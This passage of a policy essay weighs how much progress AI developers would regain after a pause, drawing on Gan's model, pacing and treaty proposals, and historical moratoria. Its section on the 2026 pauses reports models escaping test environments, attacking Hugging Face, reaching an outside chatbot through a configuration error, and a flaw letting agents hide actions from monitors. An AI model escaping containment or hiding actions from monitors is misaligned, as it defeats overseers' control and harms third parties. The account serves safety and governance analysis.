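|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 times normal | 3 times |
| 1 year | 3 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 years | 1.5 times | 1.25 times |

Six months seems to be about the shortest feasible time. A large training run takes around 100 days. Before it starts, the developer has to take chips away from serving customers, prepare the data and test the method at smaller scales, and afterwards it has to post-train the model. The chips would also have to be in place already, as they would be if companies had kept building data centres to serve customers throughout the pause.

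If spending had stayed frozen instead, most of the chips would not exist. The factor of 20 would be within reach soon, but the other factor of 11 would depend on data centres that take about two years to build and factories that take several. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, reports that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. Because AI already uses nearly all of both, manufacturers could not meet a sudden wave of orders just by taking capacity from other customers, and would have to build new plants. The catch-up would then fall in the lower rows of the table.

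In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) formally models the catch-up after a pause. The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates programming and one that beats top experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Gan assumes that compute quadruples every year, that quadrupling research compute doubles research speed, and that more capable models do research faster. In one scenario, a developer stops all capability research for the first 12 months while its stock of chips keeps growing, then resumes with the same share of its chips on research as before.

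In this model, the research capacity available by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. Without a pause, the dangerous period lasts 18 months and takes 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83 units. A developer that begins at month 12 finishes when 2^(t/12) = 2 + 1.83, at about month 23. The 12-month pause delays the end by only five months, and the developer gets through the dangerous period in 11 months, about 1.6 times as fast as without the pause. The developer makes up a little over half the delay, which is close to Christiano's guess for g. The result assumes, as Gan does, that research speed rises with the square root of compute. It also leaves out the time needed to restart large projects and any progress in methods during the pause.

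Gan then considers how the faster catch-up affects risk. The scenario uses an example from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, that gives a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan divides the risk into two parts. One grows with each month that a model of a given strength is in use, and the other grows with each step to a stronger model, however quickly the developer takes it. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because the developer waits while its models are still fairly harmless and later spends less time with very dangerous ones. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance of catastrophe.

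This result assumes that taking a step faster does not make it more dangerous, an assumption Belrose would reject. If it does, a quick catch-up could add risk. Gan acknowledges this and calls it "the overhang worry". Nobody has measured how the danger of a step depends on its speed.

### Using the extra chips for something else

The chips that make a jump possible could also be used for safety work. After a year in which compute quadruples, a developer can follow its original research schedule, one year late, with a quarter of the share of chips it would have used. In Gan's scenario, that is an eighth of its compute instead of half. Gan calls this a "replay", and it frees the remaining chips for safety research or customers. If the developer moves its research compute to safety work for the first 12 months and then replays the old schedule, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%.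 If it resumes with its full share of research compute after a similar pause, the chance is 20%, but that pause begins six weeks later, so the two results are not exactly comparable.

The size of these reductions depends on how productive safety research is in the model. Gan fitted that productivity to the AI Futures Project's judgments and admits that nobody knows its true value. The arithmetic of the replay doesn't depend on it. An overhang causes a jump only if developers are allowed to put all the extra chips into capability research, and a regulator who can enforce a pause might also be able to enforce a slow restart. But the restart takes 18 months in Gan's scenario, and rivals and investors would press for a faster one throughout.

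Several proposals of 2026 would control the division of compute from the beginning and never impose a fixed cap. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for the American government:

- A temporary pause, in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company has to publish, with the remaining 5% for work on capabilities.
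- A rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.
- A limit on risk, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, which independent assessors would judge.

These kinds of pause leave quite different overhangs. Under the complete pause, companies keep buying chips to serve customers, so the largest training run they could do afterward keeps growing. The AI Futures Project adds that companies might generate and store training data during the pause, which would speed up the restart. Under minimum shares, the compute available for capability research grows along with the company's total compute. Gan's version of the rule leaves 7.7% of compute for capability research, where an unrestricted developer would use 50%. Lifting the rule would therefore multiply that research compute by 6.5, whether the rule had lasted one year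 or five. In the two-year example with a fixed cap, the gap exceeds a factor of 6.5 after about 14 months and keeps growing fivefold a year.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a milder pause in which capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, leaving a 3.3-fold gap. Companies would log every workload with its chip-hours, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen argue that companies determined to cheat could defeat simple logging, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%.

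The nine-month lag on models leaves a nine-month gap in the quality of a company's AI researchers. Anthropic adopted a much shorter version, a 14-day wait, in November 2026, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (2026). The limit on risk is the only one of the four that would apply directly to a jump, since assessors could refuse a large step they thought dangerous. It is also the hardest for assessors to apply, because they would have to quantify the risk of a kind of event that has never happened.

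| Design | Possible gain in the two-year example | What enforcement takes |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on run size only | 225-fold, of which up to 9-fold may arrive during the pause | Finding every large run, which gets harder as chips spread and methods improve |
| Cap, with chip production halted | Up to 9-fold, from better methods | Control of a few factories, and tracking of chips already sold |
| Cap, with research on methods halted | 25-fold, from more and better chips | Inspectors inside companies, and a watch on individual researchers |
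| Cap, with both halted | Close to 1 | All of the above |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 3- to 6.5-fold in research compute, however long the rule lasts | Audited records of how companies use their chips |
| Gradual lifting of any of these | The same total, spread over the period of lifting | An authority that keeps its power after the pause ends |

A limit on chips would probably make the gain less than ninefold, because researchers need chips for experiments. But companies that could no longer scale up might look harder for efficient methods. Stein-Perlman doubted this, since he saw no reason for companies to have neglected such methods before. A reader replied that researchers who expect twice as much compute next year look for different things from researchers who expect no increase. If so, a limit could speed up progress in methods, including some that would also work on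 larger clusters once the limit ended.

### Treaties that limit chips or research

Halting production of new chips would be easier than most people expect, because only a handful of companies make the memory, the packaging and the most advanced chips, and one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that governments could halt production outright in the worst case, and that nobody today could secretly build a factory able to make frontier AI chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) judges chips already sold much harder to track than new ones, and warns that better methods and the ability to spread training across many sites would make each untracked chip more useful.

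Research is even harder to restrict. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), governments may need to limit algorithmic progress, depending on how capable AI has become. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes one way to check compliance, in which the US and China place inspectors inside each other's AI companies with read-only access to messages, code and records of chip use.

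*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's technical governance team, uses most of these tools. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners could not keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites. At a third of their rated speed, 16 such chips would take about three weeks to complete a run of 10^22 FLOP and about six years to complete one of 10^24.

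The ban would apply far below the current frontier, since GPT-6 Astra probably took 700 to 900 times as much compute as the draft allows. Companies could keep using their existing models, so if the agreement collapsed soon after it began, developers would first return to a scale they had already reached.

Scher and colleagues justify the ban on research mainly by how fast methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the clusters that inspectors have to find shrink to a third of their size each year, until ordinary home computers become dangerous. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of Astra's size after about six years. Gundlach's results suggest it would take longer, because many improvements give their full benefit only in large runs. Scher's team also worries about sudden advances, which would give inspectors no warning. By one estimate, the Transformer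 alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

The draft treaty leaves the chip factories running while governments track what they produce. In the two-year example, this removes the ninefold gain from methods and keeps some of the gain from chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement could use its chips to advance quickly, before others could stop it. If governments instead dismantled the chips and their supply chain, they write, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder design so that people could keep using existing AI, and relied on verification and enforcement to address the risk. They would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had built up a record of success over several years, and perhaps after governments had set up a jointly monitored project to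 continue development.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere went further on chips. They proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Two members of the group write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that governments would then phase out the older chips, so that nobody could use them to restart the race. They think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

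This proposal acts more directly on the scale-up overhang than any of the others. When the pause ended, developers would have fewer chips fit for training than when it began, and would have to wait for factories to switch back. But methods would keep improving during the pause unless governments restricted research too. If they improved threefold a year, they would improve by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years, and even a small part of that would be a large jump.

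The effect on run-copies overhang depends on how engineers design the new chips. A chip with one model's parameters built permanently into its circuits can never run a stronger model. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (2026), Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the report, described a less restrictive design, chips that run only models that have passed some form of approval. After ten years there might be an enormous number of these chips, and all of them could run a much better model as soon as a regulator approved it.

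*AI breakout time*, a LessWrong proposal of September 2026, starts with a limit on the speed of the jump and derives the cap from it. The old nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. Under this plan, an AI pause would keep everyone at least two to three years away from dangerous capabilities, which the post defines as AI that improves itself without human help or that can enable attacks with biological weapons. Regulators could lengthen the breakout time by lowering the permitted level of capability or by reducing the number of chips each company holds. If a method that made training 20% more efficient leaked, regulators could order companies to delete their strongest permitted model.

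The proposal's author believes that self-improving AI is only one or two years away at current rates, so a margin of two to three years would already require destroying some existing models, including GPT-6. Whoever manages the pause would need a good estimate of how fast an unrestricted developer could advance, which is the same uncertain quantity as in the table of speeds. Partly for this reason, the author asks for a three-year margin to be confident of getting at least one year.

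### Controls strict enough to last

Matthew Barnett, who also doubts that a software intelligence explosion would go far, objected in 2023 that a pause might never end. (He is not Peter Barnett, who studied how much compute innovations need and helped to write the MIRI draft.) He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. Governments might write a ban into law, keep extending a temporary one, or set safety standards that nobody could meet. He expected a temporary pause to be extended by default, because he saw no way to prove that a new AI is safe when it might be hiding its intentions.

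Barnett argued that the overhang could prolong a pause. The longer a pause lasts, the larger the jump everyone expects when it ends, so governments may extend it repeatedly or lift it only very slowly. Someone who fears a jump would welcome a slow lifting, but Barnett considered it nearly as bad as an indefinite ban because it would hold back medicine and economic growth for a long time.

He also expected enforcement to become more intrusive each year. He thought that about 10^24 FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023, might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a treaty made hardware ten times more expensive, ordinary progress would cancel the increase within about a decade. Methods would also improve, often through small experiments and openly published ideas. He concluded that stopping this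 progress for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state, which he thought the arguments for AI catastrophe were not strong enough to justify. He was much less certain about a brief pause.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI also set their threshold at 10^24 FLOP and agree that inspectors cannot police every home computer. They therefore propose stopping the research that would make home computers dangerous, which they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do. Barnett thinks stopping research means policing what people ordinarily regard as free speech. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help authoritarian governments, but they expect a greater danger without it, since whoever built an obedient superintelligence first might hold unrivalled power.

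Stein-Perlman replied to Barnett that countries would almost certainly abandon a pause before accepting totalitarian rule to maintain it. This makes a permanent pause less likely, but a pause that collapses because countries won't accept the necessary enforcement ends suddenly, which is when an overhang does the most harm. Restrictions on chips and research would reduce what developers could do when the pause ended, but Barnett expected these controls to be the most oppressive.

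Lifting a pause gradually avoids part of this conflict, because a government would need to control the pace of the restart only for a limited time, not suppress research forever. In Gan's replay, every milestone arrives 12 months late, a tenth of the ten-year delay that worried Barnett.

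## What happened when development was restricted or paused

The size of the jump after a pause depends on how much of the lost progress developers recover, and nobody has measured that for AI. Restrictions on other technologies offer some indirect evidence. In his list of cruxes for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman wrote that the most informative case would be a technology whose equivalent of training compute grew year after year until something outside the field stopped the growth. He doubted that a great example exists, but his colleague Jeffrey Heninger looked for one.

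### A search through other technologies

Heninger looked for overhangs in two collections of historical data. One has 135 entries, most of which track the cost and output of a product over time, and the other has 21 case studies of record performance. He searched several hundred graphs for a steady trend, a halt, and then fast growth back to the trend. Where he found that pattern, he checked whether something outside the field had caused the halt and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He found no examples of an overhang in the data.

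The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years. They had not quite reached the trend Heninger extrapolated from the 1920s and 1930s when progress stopped again.

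The land speed record is a real case of an input improving during a halt and causing a burst of progress afterwards, but it is a poor guide to how soon such a burst would follow in AI. Hardly anyone had a strong reason to go faster on land, and the most expensive record cars cost millions or tens of millions of dollars. Heninger suspected that somebody would have fitted a jet engine earlier if the technology had been more important. AI developers spend thousands of times as much, so they would probably not take five years to adopt a similar improvement.

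Optical cables appear to fit the pattern better. Their capacity rose steadily, paused, and then quickly returned to its trend. But the pause had a technical cause, because the fourth generation of cables needed three new ideas to work at once, while most earlier generations had needed one. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, each following a new design. Heninger set these cases aside because they don't show what happens when a policy stops progress and then ends. They have some bearing on the classical argument, in which researchers are waiting for a missing insight, because they show that a field can stall when it lacks several ideas and then recover quickly.

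Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, is the clearest example of a ban that a government later reversed completely. During those years, industrial methods improved and other countries went on brewing and distilling. Heninger could not find comparable production costs from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after it than before, so he saw no sign of a sudden fall in price. Consumption is a weak substitute for cost, though, and people had been making alcohol for thousands of years, so there was no rapid trend to return to.

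Most of the several hundred graphs contain no outside interruption, so they can't show whether interruptions lead to catch-up. Only the handful of technologies that an outside event stopped are relevant to that question. Of those that Heninger describes, one partly caught up, one lacks the necessary data, and one, nuclear power, is in dispute.

The cost of building American reactors fell in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Heninger calculated that if repealing the rules brought costs down to where the old trend would have taken them, nuclear power would become a million times cheaper, whereas its advocates hope only for a tenfold saving. His trend line rests on data from 1963 to 1966, and the price of steel and concrete would prevent a millionfold fall, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the overhang argument than it seems. A commenter on LessWrong argued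 instead that nuclear power is an overhang, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that companies have mostly not built. If regulators relaxed the rules, the commenter expected the industry to grow slowly while it rebuilt its workforce and suppliers, and then faster.

Another commenter offered the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a counterexample. The treaty nearly stopped the construction of new battleships until it lapsed in 1936, while aircraft and engines kept improving. American naval tonnage then rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945, and by the commenter's weighted count the number of aircraft carriers rose more than eightfold. Heninger checked the tonnage data with a naval historian's help and concluded that they were too poor to use, with errors of a factor of ten in places. The apparent jump also showed up only for the United States and perhaps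 Italy. He thought a country's tonnage mostly reflects how much it chooses to spend on its navy, and another reader similarly attributed the fleet's growth to the war.

The treaty is more useful as evidence of how governments respond to a cap. The United States found ways to build better ships within the weight limits, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan withdrew. A limit on the size of training runs would invite all four responses.

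### Why catch-up might be rare

Heninger gave three reasons, which he called speculative, for expecting little overhang after a pause. The first is that temporary bans tend to last. When a ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it still exists, while the industry that opposes it has become poorer. He cited a study of closely decided state referendums that found about 40% of the policies still in force a century later. In Germany in 2011, a three-month shutdown of some reactors after the Fukushima accident became part of a permanent phase-out.

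The second reason is hype. New technologies depend on investors' hopes, and a ban gives investors and students reason to doubt that this one will be the next big thing. Money can return quickly when a ban ends, but people who have changed careers come back slowly, if at all. The third is the fall in demand for chips, which one reply to Belrose also predicted. Land-speed racers were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so a halt in racing did not slow the engines' development, whereas AI is a large part of the market for advanced chips.

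A reader of the AI Impacts version of the study pointed out that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, which a pause stops. If progress in AI is limited mainly by compute, which keeps getting cheaper, a pause would hold it back less, making overhang more likely. Heninger considered hardware overhang a plausible danger but not the default forecast. He thought AI progress would more probably resume at a similar or slower rate, if governments lifted the ban at all.

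### Recombinant DNA and nuclear tests

Two moratoria come closer to an AI pause than a racing car does, because in each the people with the capability agreed to stop.

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked biologists to defer two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, in which researchers splice genes from one organism into another. The deferred experiments included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and the committee asked researchers to think carefully about a third kind. Heninger incorrectly describes this as a ban on all recombinant DNA experiments. The academy could not enforce the request, but biologists complied. The Asilomar conference of February 1975 replaced the moratorium with detailed guidance that forbade some experiments and set precautions for others. The National Institutes of Health later made such guidelines a condition of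 its funding. Officials have since relaxed some of them, but the rules are still stricter than they were before 1974.

Biotechnology then advanced quickly. By 1978 a start-up, Genentech, and its academic partners had bacteria producing human insulin. This is hard to call catch-up, because the technique was barely two years old when the moratorium began and had no earlier trend to return to. The pause also lasted only about seven months, and no costly input piled up during it. The way the pause ended does carry over to AI. Researchers resumed under graded rules, starting with the safest experiments, which is roughly what proposals for a gradual restart recommend.

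The pause in nuclear testing ended less smoothly. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 with a series of tests it had clearly prepared in advance, and within two months it had set off a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. The United States resumed two weeks after the Soviet Union.

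The number of nuclear tests jumped after the pause, as it would with an overhang. Countries carried out about 55 tests in 1957 and 116 in 1958, almost none in 1959 and 1960, then about 70 in 1961 and 178 in 1962, a record that still stands. The average from 1959 to 1962 was about 63 a year, a little above the 1957 rate and well below that of 1958, so the rush made up much of the missing testing but not all of it. However, tests measure effort rather than the quality of weapons, and effort rose partly because of the crisis over Berlin, much as naval tonnage rose with the war. The case is better evidence of how a pause can fail than of how much capability builds up during one. Weapons laboratories kept working on designs throughout, and the side that had prepared to resume testing could choose when to do so. In 1963 a treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and the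 major powers moved their testing underground.

### Chips withheld from China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China. This is a leaky cap on hardware that limits some developers but not their competitors. Nvidia first responded with the A800, a cut-down version of its older A100 chip. The H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, followed in 2023, and the United States restricted both the A800 and the H800 that October.

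DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which it released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It keeps a compressed record of the text it has read, and it does much of its arithmetic with less precise numbers. Its engineers also reserved part of each chip to manage traffic between chips, a direct response to the H800's weakness. With six operations per parameter for each of 14.8 trillion training tokens, the final run took

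6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 came 21 months after GPT-4, used about a sixth of the compute, and was at least as good. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 2.8-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, ordinary progress over 21 months would also have cut it about sixfold. DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of that rate, because V3 was better than the original GPT-4. Amodei, who supports the export controls, argued in January 2025 that V3 was in line with the expected fall in costs. On this evidence, a shortage of chips did not stop Chinese developers from improving their methods, and it is hard to show that it sped them up.

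DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could use them on much larger clusters. Methods that researchers find under a cap can therefore help developers without one, and could also help a developer whose cap had just ended.

Copying makes the rest of the evidence hard to interpret. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, most of them Chinese, were about four months behind the leading closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, estimated a lag of four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks. If effective compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year from larger training runs and threefold from better methods, a four-month lag corresponds to a gap in effective compute of about 2.5 times, and a seven-month lag to a gap of about 5 times. American developers' advantage in chips may be much larger than that.

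Part of the explanation is that followers can copy the leaders. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had signs of DeepSeek doing this with its models, and the investment firm Invesco, in *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, expects distillation to keep making leading capabilities cheaper within months. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. In a worldwide pause there would be no one ahead to copy, so the short lag of Chinese models is a poor guide to how quickly everybody would recover.

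The controls also don't show what happens when a limit ends, because Washington has tightened and loosened them several times but never lifted them.

### The pauses of 2026

The first deliberate halts in frontier training followed a security failure. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then allowed the work to resume in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score.

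OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest run restarted on 28 August under new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a frontier developer holding back a model over cyber concerns. Anthropic at first said its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, but at the end of August it disclosed that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

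OpenAI paused training a second time in September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported the incident as a sign that the security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, and announced this on 23 October.

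These are pauses in training by companies with plenty of chips, so they resemble the imagined case more closely than any other example. They are also far too short to test it. At the growth rates used above for a two-year halt, the most that could accumulate during each is easy to work out:

| Length of halt | From larger runs (5-fold a year) | With better methods too (15-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
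| 11 days | 5% | 9% |
| 2 weeks | 6% | 11% |
| 6 weeks | 20% | 37% |
| 2 years | 25-fold | 225-fold |

Outsiders can't estimate the compute behind a recent model to better than a factor of two or three, so they couldn't detect a 10% gain after a pause. The halts were also partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that only some aspects of training had stopped, and research on methods could go on. Other companies also kept training, so a burst of progress at OpenAI might have come from learning what its competitors had done.

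The chips also stayed in use. OpenAI used a great deal of computing power to have large numbers of AI agents attack its own research environments, and its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Some of the compute that a full catch-up would need now goes to safeguards.

GPT-6 Astra reached customers on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), six days after the large run restarted. The restarted run was for later versions of Astra, so the release isn't evidence of a leap after the pause. OpenAI says the new security rules brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". News reports of the October restart, such as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), describe the security work but do not estimate how much progress OpenAI lost or later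 recovered.

How these pauses ended is more informative. On 1 September, after its biggest run had resumed, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. When it resumed training in October, it kept a new restriction that its most capable models would train without internet access until the company judged its safeguards adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Both pauses ended in stages and left stricter rules behind, as the Asilomar guidelines did. But a company that pauses voluntarily also chooses when to resume, and commercial pressure kept both pauses short. A government that lifted a long ban under pressure from a rival country might be less careful.

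The September pause also bears on Belrose's claim that researchers would have little to do without stronger models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents that attacked OpenAI's environments found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the faults. METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, separately found a flaw that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Eleven days was enough to find serious problems with existing models. However, most of this work was security engineering, and Belrose's argument concerned research on models' goals, so a short pause hardly tests it.

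### The calls to slow down, and their critics

By the summer the companies were talking about "pacing" rather than a "pause". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that all the frontier developers had signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work, "but neither is stopping". On 12 September Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ynet's *למה מי שבנה את טרייד ה-AI עכשיו מבקש להאט אותו*, an Israeli news report, he argues that companies can't just invest in safety while continuing to accelerate, but have to give safety time to catch up. Invesco's note describes the proposal as a slowdown, particularly in AI that improves itself, with regular outside review.

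Altman endorsed the plan within hours. In 2023 he had cited the compute overhang as a reason to prefer an early AGI, but in the same statement he expected developers to slow down together at critical moments. The two positions are compatible if he thinks such a moment has come. How much overhang a slower pace would create depends on whether the companies keep buying chips at the same rate as before.

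The word "overhang" appeared in the argument over Amodei's essay with a different meaning. In *Frontier Overhangs*, an article in his technology newsletter Stratechery, Thompson (2026) wrote that rapid improvement in models has created several overhangs, including a "capability overhang", and that slowing down would reduce them. The claim in the pause debate is that slowing AI creates an overhang, but the two claims are about different gaps and can both be true. Thompson thinks the concern for safety is sincere but finds it suspicious that a slowdown would also suit the companies' business. He rejects the case for pacing mainly because he doubts that anyone can foresee the future well enough to justify it.

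Several critics argued that a slowdown could benefit AI developers commercially. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, said that most business customers don't use the newest models, so developers would earn more by selling what they already have. A slowdown might also bring rules that hurt their cheaper Chinese and open competitors. Chris Selland, who teaches entrepreneurship, thought the pace would moderate without any agreement, because it makes sense to advance only as fast as the market can absorb new models. Minyang Jiang of the lender Credibly objected that anyone who pulled back would lose ground to whoever kept going. In *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, Hsiao (2026) agreed that a coordinated slowdown would ease the companies' finances, but noted that no public evidence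 shows that cost was the motive.

These objections matter to the overhang argument because developers' motives affect how a slowdown ends. If Mikhailov and Selland are right, developers would be content to sell existing models and would have less reason to rush once the limits were lifted. Jiang's objection suggests a sudden ending, in which one developer abandons the slowdown and the rest follow at full speed, using all the chips they bought in the meantime.

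There is now some evidence on whether companies would keep buying chips during a slowdown. After Amodei's essay, ynet reported, an index of semiconductor shares fell by more than 4% because investors thought slower training might mean slower growth in orders. Heninger expected this response to a ban, but here it followed only a proposal. But the report also quotes the analyst Dan Ives, who called the fears noise that would not much change the roughly $5 trillion of expected investment in AI. The report adds that companies could train new models more cautiously while running existing ones for many more customers. The stock of chips would then keep growing through a slowdown, and so would both the scale-up overhang and the run-copies overhang.

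A larger fall came in November, when a market crash wiped out about $3 trillion. Some commentators blamed the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections and the regulation that investors expected to follow. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, reject that account because AI shares were already falling in October. They blame doubts about revenue, citing the research firm Gartner's estimate that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion from it. They expect data centre growth to slow even without a pause.

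Slower construction would shrink the overhang that a later pause could build up. But a crash could temporarily increase the overhang if it left companies that rent out chips with finished data centres and too few customers. A developer with money could then rent a very large cluster at short notice, using the kind of idle hardware that the classical writers had in mind. Similarly, the telecommunications crash of 2001 left a great deal of unused optical fibre in the ground, which later buyers could get cheaply.
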